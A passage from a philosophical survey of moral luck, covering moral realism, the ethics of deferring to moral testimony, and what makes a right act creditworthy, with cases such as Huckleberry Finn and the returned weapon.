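The more independent moral truth is of us, the easier it is to be right about it by accident, and the harder it is to show that our own judgements aren't right only by accident. Simple subjectivists don't have to explain a coincidence between our beliefs and the truth, but they can hardly say that a sincere bigot is mistaken. Realists can say he is mistaken even if everyone agrees with him, but they have to explain why their own beliefs are any better connected to the truth than his. Constructivists and Setiya accept that moral truth depends partly on people, to make the match between belief and truth less surprising while still leaving room for error.

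Another way to avoid the coincidence is to hold that there are more truths. On Mark Balaguer's theory of mathematics, which Clarke-Doane discusses, every consistent mathematical theory is true of some collection of objects, so mathematicians need only be consistent to have a true theory. A realist about ethics might similarly say that different communities use "good" for different properties, and that each community can know truths about the property it means.

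Street objected in 2006 that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes would then determine whose use of "good" is better. Williamson replied in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both communities could still be stating truths that do not depend on their minds. Clarke-Doane agrees in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), but thinks this kind of realism leaves open the question of what to do. In his example, we ought to kill one person to save five, but we "ought-twin" not to, where "ought-twin" expresses another community's similar concept. Someone who knew both facts would still have to decide which to act on.

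A realist can answer that we ought to do what we ought to do. Clarke-Doane accepts this, but points out that we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. He thinks the problem affects every theory on which moral verdicts state facts, and that only expressivists who treat "What ought I to do?" as the question of what to do can avoid it. If he is right, a realist who posits many moral properties no longer needs luck to believe moral truths, but it may still be luck that his community came to use the word "ought" for a property worth acting on.

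## Verdicts copied or accepted from other people

The copier accepts a neighbour's judgement that the borrower should not return the weapon. How lucky he is to be correct depends on why he listened to that neighbour.

A person's moral judgement may be correct by accident because they copied it from whoever was nearest. Philosophers often discuss Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to have doubts about eating it. She asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that thoughtful people disagree about meat, so Eleanor would have believed the opposite if she had happened to ask one of the many who see nothing wrong with eating it. If eating meat is wrong, Eleanor is correct, but she doesn't know that it is wrong or understand why.

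Or he may have had good reason to trust this neighbour in particular. Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, describes Kevin, a lecturer deciding whether to fail a student with problems at home. He emails Lois, a more experienced colleague, who is in a hurry and replies only that it would be wrong. Harman thinks Kevin now knows this, provided that Lois is wise about such things and Kevin is aware that she is. But he doesn't understand why it would be wrong, because Lois hasn't told him what settled the matter.

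People also imitate others to learn. Sliwa compares learning to recognise unfairness with learning to read X-rays. A trainee has to look at many images before she can tell disease from harmless white blotches for herself. Until then, she knows what the difficult ones show only by asking her supervisor. Children learn morality in much the same way. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, describes their reliance on adults as training wheels, which they should try to do without as they grow up.

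A trusted source can also be mistaken. If Lois was wrong about the student, Kevin's verdict is false, and Harman tentatively suggests that he was not justified in believing her. In her view, ordinary life gives everyone so much evidence about purely moral questions that nobody can be justified in believing a false answer. For example, anyone who has been in pain has evidence that other people's pain matters. This is plausible for cruelty, but it is hard to see what evidence Kevin's experience would give him about whether to fail a particular student.

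### Train times and eating meat

It is normal to believe a stranger who says that the train leaves at 9:15, but it would be odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because he said so, even if he is usually right about such things. Philosophers use the term "moral deference" for accepting a moral verdict on someone's word without grasping the reasons for it.

Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that this difference is a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, and relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, replied that the puzzle arises for any theory on which the answer to a moral question does not depend on who is asking, including some forms of constructivism.

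The puzzle concerns only "pure" deference, in which the adviser supplies the moral verdict itself. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as a map app gives directions. He thinks something is wrong with relying on it, depending on what one asks. It is fine to rely on someone else about how much animals suffer. It is a little more troubling to ask a priest which of your own values matters more in a particular case, and worse to adopt a value you never held because the priest tells you to.

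Howell thinks that bias and the difficulty of identifying experts can't fully explain why people distrust moral advice. Suppose a man loses his memory and discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably believe it again. But if he discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that belief for this reason alone, even though his former self was surely not trying to manipulate him.

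Robert Hopkins suggested in 2007 that people can get moral knowledge from what others tell them, but that some further norm forbids them to use it. Philosophers use "pessimists" for those who see something wrong with pure moral deference and "optimists" for those who defend it. Some optimists deny that there is any special puzzle, as Lillehammer (2014) does in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*.

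### What the copier doesn't understand

Alison Hills, a leading pessimist, thinks that what moral deference fails to provide is understanding. According to Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, a person understands why a verdict is correct only if he believes it, believes the right explanation of it, and has six abilities. Suppose the verdict is that the borrower should not return the weapon, and the explanation is that its owner is mad and might hurt someone. For a similar case, suppose that a drunk man asks a friend to give back his car keys. The copier would then have to be able to:

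1. follow someone else's explanation of why the borrower should not return the weapon;
2. explain this in his own words;
3. conclude that the borrower should not return it, given that the owner is dangerous;
4. conclude that the friend should not return the keys, given that their owner is drunk;
5. give the danger as the explanation when told that the borrower should keep the weapon;
6. give the drunkenness as the explanation when told that the friend should keep the keys.

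If the copier can say only that his neighbour told him so, he lacks the second and fifth abilities. If he has to ask his neighbour about the keys too, he also lacks the fourth. He may still have the first, because people can often follow an explanation they could not have thought of themselves. The loan-denier would say that the friend should keep the keys, but give the wrong explanation.

The copier might also be an intelligent man who has all six abilities but didn't bother to think. He still wouldn't understand his verdict, because he has no belief about why it is correct. But he could come to understand it in a moment, whereas someone without the abilities would need practice. Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to do something, and a person can't usually learn to ride a bicycle just by listening to instructions.

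The neighbour could have given his reason along with his verdict. The copier might then repeat that the owner is dangerous and still have no idea what to do about the keys. But if the reason made sense to him, he might understand the case as well as the neighbour does. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when our own background beliefs supply enough of what understanding requires. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, compares the testimony to a ladder that one kicks away after climbing it, because a person who understands no longer believes the verdict on someone else's word.

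Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects to separating moral understanding from moral knowledge. She defines understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and thinks Hills's list is too narrow because it leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. For example, someone who has lived with a violent man may notice a threat that others miss, even if she is no better at explaining why threats matter. On this definition too, the copier may know that the borrower should keep the weapon but understand very little, since someone can know one answer without being able to find others.

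Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, questions whether moral understanding is always about why a verdict is correct. He imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price enormously. The manager can explain why this would be wrong, but he doesn't see its wrongness as a reason not to do it. Dishaw thinks the manager fails to understand how the wrongness of an act bears on what he should do.

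Dishaw also discusses Anna, a journalist about to leave for a dangerous area. She knows that her family will worry if she tells them where she is going, and that she would have to lie to keep it from them. She thinks carefully and decides to lie. If this is the wrong decision, she can't understand why lying is right, but she does understand how both the worry and the dishonesty matter. So she may understand her situation better than a colleague who copied the correct answer from someone else.

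### What deferring might cost

Davia and Palmira question whether deference seems odd because the person gives up a valuable chance to understand. They imagine someone who knows that a neurosurgeon will erase her memory of how she made a decision. She will end up without understanding whether or not she thinks for herself, yet they find it just as odd for her to defer. Fileva adds that people often rely on their own intuitions without understanding them. Many think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. They struggle to explain the difference, but few philosophers tell them to ignore their intuitions.

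Other pessimists are more concerned about character. Howell thinks that needing to defer can reveal a fault in a person's character, and that deferring can create one. As Hills explains Howell's view, a virtuous person's beliefs, feelings and motives fit together. Someone who gives to the needy only because a friend said he should may have no desire to help them, and his new belief may be unconnected to the rest of his moral outlook. Hills replies that this need not happen, and that accepting a true verdict could be the giver's first step towards a better outlook.

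A related suggestion is that people expect a moral judgement to come with an appropriate feeling. A person who knows only that a war is unjust can be angry about the injustice, but not about the particular things that make it unjust, such as the bombing of a village. Fileva objects that people often judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without feeling much about it, and that nobody thinks they reached this judgement improperly.

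Deferring to others may also reduce a person's autonomy, or how far she makes up her own mind. Fileva points out that people who defer still choose whom to trust. But she also quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgement for years and finds that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. He regrets a whole life of deference, not one occasion. Covaci (2019) likewise argues that there may be something wrong with how often a person defers, even if she has a good excuse each time.

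Knutzen thinks it also matters how long a person relies on someone else's word. If you tell someone a fact about the mating habits of arctic foxes, they can go on believing it for 20 years just because you said so. But if you tell someone that it is wrong to hunt the foxes to extinction, and after 20 years your word is still their only reason to think so, that is disappointing. This seems right, and it explains why people don't mind when children defer.

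Fileva thinks earlier explanations paid too much attention to the individual. In her view, people in many Western societies expect every adult to help the community work out what is right, so they discourage each other from leaving the thinking to someone else. They don't expect this about physics, and some traditional and religious societies don't expect it about morality either.

A simple calculation supports part of this view. Suppose three people each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority will be correct about 78 per cent of the time. If two of them copy the third, the figure falls back to 70 per cent, because there is only one opinion. The majority of nine independent people would be correct about 90 per cent of the time. But the view has limits, since one adviser who is correct 95 per cent of the time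 would do better than the majority of the nine.

### Gambling with other people's interests

Optimists begin with ordinary cases. In one of Sliwa's examples, a couple planning their wedding wonders whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They know that their own interests could bias them, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. This seems normal, and if they kept thinking after hearing the friend's answer, they might only talk themselves out of accepting it.

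Sliwa thinks the odd cases are odd for other reasons. A man who phones a friend to ask whether to ruin his suit to save a drowning child is shockingly ignorant, but given his ignorance, he should ask. Eleanor's question about meat is so controversial that her friend's opinion settles little, just as one expert's opinion would not settle whether a disputed painting was by Monet. Other people ask for advice only so they can blame the adviser if things go wrong.

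Fileva wonders which moral questions are left to seek advice about, if it is wrong to need advice about easy ones and useless to seek it about controversial ones. The wedding example is a fair answer, because many moral questions are neither obvious nor long disputed in public. Still, Sliwa's explanation doesn't cover everything. It isn't odd to let a friend work out a restaurant tip to save yourself the trouble, but it would be odd to let her decide, for the same reason, whether you should keep a promise.

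Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, accepts that deference is "fishy" and suggests that the missing feeling explains this. But he also argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If asking an expert would reduce that risk, it may be wrong not to defer.

Suppose a manager has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions, each about how to treat a different employee, and every mistake wrongs someone equally badly. She would get 70 right on her own, and her adviser would get 90 right. If she decides for herself, she wrongs 30 people, but if she always defers, she wrongs 10. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 34 of the decisions, and the adviser will be right about 27 of these and the manager about the other 7. She would find it hard to justify the 20 extra wrongs to the people who suffered them by saying that she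 wanted to think for herself.

The manager may not know how good her adviser is. Suppose he is right either 90 per cent of the time or only half the time. She should then defer only if she is more than 50 per cent sure that he is the more reliable kind, since at exactly 50 per cent his expected accuracy is 70 per cent, the same as hers.

A pessimist could also say that she will never improve unless she practises, but she would do better to follow the adviser's verdicts and study the cases afterwards, as a trainee can learn to read X-rays without treating patients on her own guesses. Suppose that after making 100 decisions alone she would become 95 per cent reliable, slightly better than the adviser. She would commit 20 extra wrongs while practising and then avoid only 5 in every 100 decisions. She would need another 400 decisions to make up for them, and the people who benefited would be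 different from those who suffered.

If the decisions were trivial, the manager could reasonably accept a few more mistakes to learn faster, so these numbers don't show that people should always defer. But where mistakes would seriously harm others, Enoch's argument is convincing, and many pessimists can accept it. Hills compares deference to drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one should not try to imitate her. Likewise, some people should develop their own moral judgement, while others would do better to find someone reliable and do as they are told. She still thinks deferring is less than ideal, but something can be less than ideal without being bad, as the blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) observes.

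### Deferring to an equal

Davia and Palmira offer a different explanation of why deference seems odd. In their example, John slaps a man for interpreting his question uncharitably at a colloquium, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible. This is meant to be pure deference, so Stephanie can't know more than John about the non-moral facts or be less biased, less tired or more sober. But then she seems no better placed than he is to judge. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and even those who think peers should take each other's opinions seriously recommend compromising or suspending judgement, not complete deference.

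If John and Stephanie each answer about 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, he gains nothing on average by adopting her answers, and he loses a useful check. If they judged independently and agreed, their shared answer would be correct about 84 per cent of the time, but his agreement adds no evidence if he only repeats what she says.

Someone might object that Stephanie could know more about morality itself. Davia and Palmira reply that people who use the puzzle against realism can't say this, because they would be conceding that there are independent moral facts for her to know. This is a good reply to McGrath's puzzle, but it doesn't explain why relying on Howell's app would seem odd even if the app were far more reliable than its users. Davia and Palmira also accept that there may be moral experts to whom people can properly defer, so their explanation covers only some of the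 cases that trouble pessimists.

John's verdict about the slap is probably false, but neither side thinks it is false because he got it from Stephanie. Hills accepts that someone who gives customers the right change only because he was told to does the right thing, though she denies that his act has moral worth. Howell finds it hard to fault the act of deferring and looks for the fault in the person who defers. So if the neighbour is right about the weapon, the person who copies his verdict is right too, even if he asked him only because they live next door to each other.

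## When a person deserves credit for doing right

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same fair price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does his duty, but Kant denies that his act has moral worth or that he deserves credit for doing right. Kant says in the preface that people must act for the sake of the moral law. Otherwise, their acts' conformity to it is "only very contingent and precarious", because a motive that isn't moral will sometimes lead to right acts and often to wrong ones. Simmons's *Kant on Moral Worth* (1989) gives the example of a shopkeeper who deals fairly while she has competitors but may start cheating once she has cornered the market.

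Nearly everyone who writes about moral worth agrees that an act has none if it is right only by accident. To give someone credit for a success is to say that it was her doing. If you fall off a balcony and a man who happens to be standing below breaks your fall, he has saved you, but, as Isserow says of a similar case, he deserves no praise for it.

The disagreement is about what makes a right act accidental. Kant's remark suggests that the shopkeeper does right by accident because his motive is too unreliable. But Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that the pursuit of profit always leads to right acts. The shopkeeper would never cheat anyone in that world, but she argues that he would still do right by accident. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal, and so picks a superb novel for a reason unrelated to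 its quality.

Kant may not need the point about reliability either. According to Kahn's *The Motive of Duty and Kantian Moral Worth*, Kant gives acts done from duty a special worth because they are instances of good willing, and he thinks only a good will is unconditionally good.

To deserve credit for doing right, a person must have a motive that is connected with what is right about the act. A motive that merely tends to produce right acts is not enough. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of connection. On the first view, which could be called the features view, the person must act for the reasons that make the act right, such as someone's need for help. On the rightness view, she must act because the act is right.

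### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly and Julia Markovits both defend the features view. Markovits holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the person's reasons for doing it coincide with the reasons that morally justify it. Neither philosopher requires the person to think of these reasons as moral, or even to believe that she is doing right.

Their best case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, he believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him is stealing. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to turn him in. When the opportunity comes, he can't go through with it, and he decides that he is weak-willed and might as well stay a bad boy. Huck does the right thing, even though he incorrectly judges it to be wrong.

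Whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him from turning Jim in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks he was merely soft-hearted, and Arpaly agrees that on this interpretation he did something good by accident. But she prefers an interpretation in which Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, without ever thinking it through. On the raft, he has found that Jim talks as he does, knows what he knows and shares his superstitions. To his own surprise, he even apologises to Jim, which was unthinkable in his society. If Huck couldn't turn Jim in, and the reason was that Jim is a person, then he acted for the reason that makes helping Jim right.

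Arpaly thinks people like Huck are common. For example, a student waves around his copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates. Most of us would call him a good person who is bad at abstract thinking, rather than a bad person who keeps doing good by luck.

Arpaly adds that people deserve more credit the more deeply they care. One woman gives to charity even through a severe depression, another gives only when nothing is troubling her, and a third gives because the charity rang on a Sunday morning and her credit card was near the bed. All three may give because people need help, but they don't care about it equally. Joseph Goebbels wrote in his diaries about attacks of compassion for the victims of the Nazi regime, which he called "weakness of will" and put down to fatigue and stress. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired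 to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. She doesn't think he would deserve praise as Huck does, even if he acted for the same reasons. This fits her view that credit depends on how deeply a person cares, since he acted on his concern for the victims only when he was exhausted.

### Jean's favour

Supporters of the rightness view think that good-hearted motives are as unreliable as the shopkeeper's. The Kant scholar Barbara Herman made this argument in 1981 with the example of someone who wants to help a person struggling to carry a heavy load out of a museum. The person carrying it could be an artist or an art thief, and a simple desire to help would lead to the same act in either case.

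Sliwa's example is Jean, who gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to save him from a great embarrassment. Jean does the right thing, and she does it for the reason that makes it right. But nothing in her motive rules out killing her friend's ex-boyfriend if that had been the only way to save her friend from embarrassment, so Sliwa concludes that it was a fluke that she did right.

This is a little unfair to Jean. Isserow replies that she herself would gladly help a friend set up a new computer, but it doesn't follow that she would help the friend set off a nuclear bomb. Course notes from Pomona College similarly defend David Hume, who based morality on sympathy, against Herman by pointing out that a sympathetic person would think of the thief's victims as well as the thief.

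The wish to do right can also lead people to act wrongly. Someone who thinks it her duty to give famine aid might give so much that she ruins the farmers of the country she is trying to help. Thomas Hurka points out that a dutiful person could also help Herman's art thief, if she wrongly believed that helping people matters more than respecting property.

Arpaly describes a man who does right because he wants to do right, but still does it by accident. Ron is an extremist who believes that it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew but not wrong to kill people in general. He very much wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and refrains only because he wants to do the right thing. Tamara's ethnicity is morally irrelevant, so Ron deserves no credit for sparing her.

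Sliwa therefore holds that a right act has moral worth if and only if the person does it out of concern for doing what is right and knows that it is right. Ron wouldn't meet the knowledge condition, because his belief about Tamara depends on a false principle. But Singh objects that this condition does not favour the rightness view, because a supporter of the features view could just as well require that people know which features make their acts right.

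Zoë Johnson King, another supporter of the rightness view, says that an act has moral worth when someone deliberately does the right thing. Since "deliberate" is the opposite of "accidental", such acts are not right by accident. Singh accepts this but thinks it leaves the main question open, because Johnson King doesn't say what it is to do the right thing deliberately.

### Reasons that the agent takes to be moral

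Singh thinks both views allow people to do right by accident. In one of his examples, a surgeon called Jack is hiking when a snake bites a stranger, who faints. Jack cuts the skin near the bite to drain the venom, which is the right thing to do. In the first version, he does it because draining venom from wounds fascinates him. Nobody would give him moral credit for that. In the second version, which Singh calls Venom*, Jack wants to save the stranger's life, but only because saving lives interests him in the same way. He sees nothing morally significant in it and doesn't care about doing right.

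Venom* is meant to refute the features view, because saving a life does make the act right. Singh admits that the second Jack seems less creepy than the first, but he thinks they deserve equally little credit, since neither sees any moral point in his act. This is convincing if the second Jack is interested in saving lives as a collector is interested in stamps, but less so if he wants the stranger to live for the stranger's own sake. He would then care about the stranger much as Huck cares about Jim, whatever he thinks about morality.

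Singh's example of Anna is harder to explain on the features view. Anna tells her friend a painful truth with no thought for the friend's feelings. She values honesty in the right way, but she would have told the truth however much it hurt, so she doesn't deserve credit for telling it when honesty happened to matter more than the hurt. In *Acting Solely from Good Motives and the Problem of Indifference*, Chan draws a stronger conclusion from cases of indifference, arguing that someone who acts only from good motives can still be indifferent to what matters most, and that this can make her act bad on the whole.

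Singh argues against the rightness view with the example of Simon, who helps a friend move house at short notice because it is the right thing to do. Simon thinks that doing right means benefiting one's friends and harming one's enemies, a definition of justice that Polemarchus defends in the *Republic*. Simon is correct that he should help with the move, and he sincerely wants to do right. But his idea of what is right is so mistaken that he is lucky to have acted on it when a friend needed help, rather than when he had a chance to harm an enemy.

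Singh's own view combines the two. An act has moral worth if and only if the person does it for sufficient moral reasons "as such". This involves three conditions:

1. The reasons she acts on must be strong enough to make the act right.
2. They must move her because she takes them to count morally.
3. They must also move her because she takes them to be strong enough to settle what is right.

Jack doesn't meet the second condition in either version, Anna doesn't meet the third, and Singh thinks Simon doesn't meet even the first. The concern for doing right makes a person look for moral reasons and weigh them against each other, rather than being one more reason to weigh. Singh allows that a person can still earn full credit if she overlooks a very weak consideration.

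Huck seems to be a problem for this view because he thinks he is doing wrong. Singh replies that Huck tacitly recognises that Jim's being a person is a moral reason to help him, although he would never describe it that way. Otherwise it would be a mystery why Jim's being a person moves him at all. The apology Arpaly mentions supports Singh. People usually apologise to someone they think they have wronged, so Huck must already have had some sense that he owed Jim something. But if moral recognition can be this deeply hidden, it will often be hard to tell Huck from the Jack in Venom*, who has none.

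### What the agent would have done otherwise

Sliwa's objection to Jean depends on what Jean would have done in a different situation. Isserow thinks this way of arguing creates a dilemma for everyone. Suppose a dog-lover risks her life to save a group of strangers. If her dog had also been in danger, she would have saved the dog instead. This is no reason to withhold praise from her, since her dog was not in danger. But if we may consider only what actually moved someone, we seem unable to explain why a right act was not a fluke.

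Requiring knowledge doesn't avoid the dilemma. Sliwa says that a person who knows she is doing right could not easily have been mistaken, which is again a claim about what would have happened in other situations. Isserow thinks that requiring knowledge also sets the standard too high. People want to be able to praise children, who have little moral insight, and people with a bad past who are beginning to do better. Her own example is John, who rescues a drowning child although he is only slightly more confident that he ought to than that he ought not to.

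Sliwa tries to soften the requirement with the example of Peter, who does his best to help but unwittingly gives money to a charity that makes a famine worse. He deserves no praise for supporting that charity, but she thinks he can deserve praise for giving away part of his income and for following expert advice, both of which he knew to be right. Isserow replies that this doesn't resolve John's case, because it would be odd to praise him for scanning the water and swimming towards the child but not for saving her.

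Isserow's solution is that a person does right non-accidentally if she meets two conditions. She must care, for its own sake, either about doing right or about what makes the act right. She must also bring the right act about competently, which requires a justified belief that she ought to do it. Isserow takes this idea of competence from Gwen Bradford's work on achievement. Cara, who tosses a coin to decide whether to donate to famine relief, cares about her duty but has no such belief. Jean can meet both conditions, whatever she might have done to the ex-boyfriend. Isserow compares her to parents who make great sacrifices for their children. People praise these parents even while suspecting that they would treat other children unfairly if those children's interests conflicted with their own children's.

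This solves the dilemma, but it seems to give credit for some acts that are right only by accident. Singh's Dora wrongly believed that a concert was for charity and had forgotten her promise to a friend. Suppose her misleading evidence also convinced her that she ought to go, and she went for that reason. She cares about doing right, her belief is justified, and going is right, so she appears to meet both of Isserow's conditions. But going is right only because of the promise. The loan-denier would also meet the conditions if he kept the weapon because a trustworthy teacher had taught him that nobody needs to repay a loan. Isserow could exclude both cases by requiring that the belief be justified at least partly by something that makes the act right. John would still earn credit, because his reason for thinking he should jump in is that a child is drowning.

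### A text message from the rabbi

In *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases* (2024), Neil Sinhababu uses another version of Plato's example to argue that moral worth doesn't require knowledge. William has lent Ava a weapon and is now pounding furiously on her door, demanding it back. Ava texts her rabbi, whom she knows to be an excellent moral adviser. She tells him that William might hurt someone but that the weapon belongs to William, and asks whether it would be right to return it. The rabbi replies "No", and Ava keeps the weapon.

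William then goes to Beth, who has borrowed another of his weapons, and pounds on her door. Beth texts the same words to the same rabbi. But a thief stole the rabbi's phone just after he answered Ava. The thief tosses a coin, gets tails and replies "No". Beth believes the rabbi has answered her and also keeps the weapon.

Beth's belief that she should keep the weapon is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge, because the coin could just as easily have given the opposite answer. On Sliwa's view, Ava deserves credit for keeping the weapon and Beth doesn't. J. J. Cunningham's view, on which a person must know how to respond to the reasons that make an act right, has the same result. Sinhababu thinks both women deserve equal credit. They faced the same problem, noticed the same considerations, had the same grounds for trusting the reply and did the same thing. The only difference between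 them is a theft that neither could have known about.

Sliwa could say that Beth deserves credit for asking a wise man and following what seemed to be his advice, since she knew that doing so was right. Sinhababu agrees, but he thinks Ava deserves that credit too, and he is asking about credit for keeping the weapon. He adds that Ava was nearly as lucky as Beth. If the thief had struck a few minutes earlier, Ava's answer would also have come from a coin toss. The difference between getting an answer from a coin toss and narrowly avoiding one may matter for knowledge, but it is hard to see why it should matter for praise.

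Huang (2025) replies in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?* that the example doesn't work once the details are filled in. Either the women accept the rabbi's one-word answer without further thought, or they ask the rabbi to explain it.

Huang thinks neither woman deserves credit for keeping the weapon if she accepts the rabbi's advice without further thought. Rabbis make mistakes, so both women are relying on luck. Even if the rabbi never made a mistake, they would be handing their responsibility over to him. Huang compares them to people who always do what an all-knowing moral AI tells them when they are unsure. If Beth deserves no credit, her case can't be used to show that people can earn credit without knowledge.

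If they ask for an explanation, a thief who only tosses coins will soon give himself away, and Beth will stop trusting him. But a thief who has read enough moral philosophy to keep up the pretence may know as much about the question as the rabbi does, and Huang suggests that Beth would then be justified in trusting him.

The first part of this reply is the strongest, but Sliwa can't use it, because she holds that people can get moral knowledge from others and that acting on it, out of concern for doing right, is enough for moral worth. If Ava deserves no credit, Sliwa's view is false for a different reason. Someone like Hills, who thinks moral worth requires understanding, could give this reply, but it would still exaggerate how much the women left to the rabbi. Each saw for herself that William might hurt someone and that the weapon was his, and asked only which mattered more.

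The rest of the reply changes the example, in which William is at the door and Beth has to act on the answer she has. Finding out about the thief an hour later would not change why she kept the weapon. One could also add that her phone battery died as soon as the answer arrived. The well-read thief still answered by tossing a coin, so he passed on none of his knowledge. Beth may be justified in believing him, as Sinhababu said from the start, but Huang's third possibility doesn't give her the knowledge she lacks.

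The case against the knowledge requirement doesn't depend on advice. Suppose the woman who mistook the weapon owner's twin for the owner is herself the borrower. Without a rabbi's advice, she concludes that the owner has become dangerous, and she keeps the weapon so that he won't hurt anyone. Her belief is true because of a fever she hasn't heard about. She doesn't know that he is dangerous, but she seems to deserve as much credit as if she had seen the owner himself.

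However, Sinhababu goes too far when he concludes that moral worth is never open to this kind of luck. Dora can also have a justified, true belief that she ought to go to the concert, yet she deserves no credit for the rightness of going. Beth and the woman who saw the twin differ from her because they act to prevent an injury, and the risk of injury is what makes it right to keep the weapon. They are lucky in how they came to believe that they should keep it, whereas Dora is lucky that there was any good reason to do what she did.

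### More than one motive

Each of these people had one main motive, but most people have several. Friedrich Schiller made fun of Kant with a character who gladly helps his friends, worries that he enjoys it too much to be virtuous, and is told to despise them and then help them with aversion. Kant invites the joke by describing a kind man who liked helping people until grief deadened his feelings. When the man still makes himself help someone, purely from duty, Kant says that his act has genuine moral worth for the first time.

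In 1979, Richard Henson suggested that Kant had two models of moral worth, and named them after military documents. A battle citation honours a victory against the odds, so an act earns one only if respect for duty was the sole motive in its favour. A fitness report records that a soldier is ready for duty, so an act earns a good one if respect for duty was present and would have been enough by itself, even if the person had other motives too. Henson thought that Kant used the battle-citation model in the *Groundwork* and the fitness-report model in his later work.

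Herman replied that neither model can do what Kant needs in the *Groundwork*. She thinks credit depends on the motive the person acted on, which she calls the primary motive. The table applies the three proposals to a shopkeeper who charges a fair price. A motive is "enough" if it alone would have led the shopkeeper to charge that price.

| Duty | Profit | Battle citation | Fitness report | Herman |
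|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | Absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enough | Present, not enough | No | Yes | If she acted from duty |
| Enough | Enough | No | Yes | If she acted from duty |
| Present, not enough | Enough | No | No | No |
| Present, not enough | Present, not enough | No | No | No |
| Absent | Enough | No | No | No |

Philosophers call an act overdetermined when each of its motives would have been enough by itself. The battle citation model seems too strict about such acts, because it would deny the shopkeeper credit merely for having noticed that honesty pays. But the fitness report model, which gives her credit if duty alone would have been enough, may be too generous. Suppose laziness pulls her away from honest dealing with a strength of 2, while duty pulls her towards it with a strength of 5 and profit with a strength of 8. She deals honestly, and she would do so from duty alone,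 since 5 is more than 2. Now suppose she corners the market, so that profit favours cheating. Laziness and profit now have a combined strength of 10 against duty's 5, and she cheats.

Simmons uses this possibility against Henson, though he thinks it is a mistake to treat duty as a motive that can be stronger or weaker. For Kant, what matters is the principle on which a person acts. One shopkeeper's principle is always to be honest, and another's is to be honest except when it doesn't pay. They may behave identically for years, and a sense of duty may be enough to keep each of them honest while profit is not at stake. But only the first has put duty above profit. Simmons makes the same criticism of Herman, who also allows the motive of duty to vary in strength.

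Simmons allows that a shopkeeper can keep the credit for her honesty even if she cheats ten years later, since she may have been fully committed to honesty at first and become corrupt afterwards. What she would do if she had a monopoly matters only as evidence of what her principle is now. Isserow similarly thinks that hypothetical cases are only evidence about a person's actual motives.

Noa Latham raises a different objection to Herman's proposal. According to Ferguson's *Kant on Duty in the Groundwork*, Latham argues that it makes no sense for someone to have several motives for an act and be moved by only one of them. This seems too strong. A man may love his aunt and also want to inherit her house, yet visit her today only because she is ill. But Latham has a point about people who have both motives in mind and feel the force of both. It may then be false that they acted on only one.

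Herman also gives duty a background role as a "limiting condition" on other motives. The Pomona notes compare this to thrift. A thrifty person doesn't buy a car just because it is cheap, since she has to want a car first, but thrift will stop her from buying one that costs too much. Duty similarly stops a person from doing what she wants if it would be wrong, and otherwise leaves her to act on her other motives. Unlike thrift, duty can also move someone to act by itself. On this account, duty and pleasure can coexist, so Schiller's character doesn't need to despise his friends.

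Some philosophers think that duty in this background role is enough for moral worth, but Herman requires it to be the primary motive. Her stricter view seems right about credit for particular acts. Suppose a mother feeds her child out of love, but would have stopped if feeding him had been wrong. Her willingness to stop may reflect well on her, but it wasn't why she fed him. Simmons can explain both reactions, because he distinguishes the worth of an act from the worth of a person. If the mother is committed to helping others on principle, she has moral worth even when she acts from love, but the act doesn't have moral worth in Kant's sense, because it didn't come from duty.

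A supporter of the features view would more readily credit her for the dinner itself, because the child's hunger both moved her and made feeding him right. So even if Schiller is unfair to Kant about pleasure, a real disagreement about love remains.

The shopkeeper in the table's fifth row, who needs both motives because neither is enough alone, looks bad on all three proposals. *The Moral Worth of Mixed Actions* rejects the assumption that a good motive must be enough by itself, and recommends weighing the total goodness of a person's motives against their total badness. This seems fairer to someone whose courage fails without a little help. A witness may testify against a violent neighbour partly because it is right and partly because her sister has promised to sit beside her. If she would have stayed at home without her sister, it would be harsh to say that her sense of duty earned her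 no credit.

### The man who wants to keep the weapon

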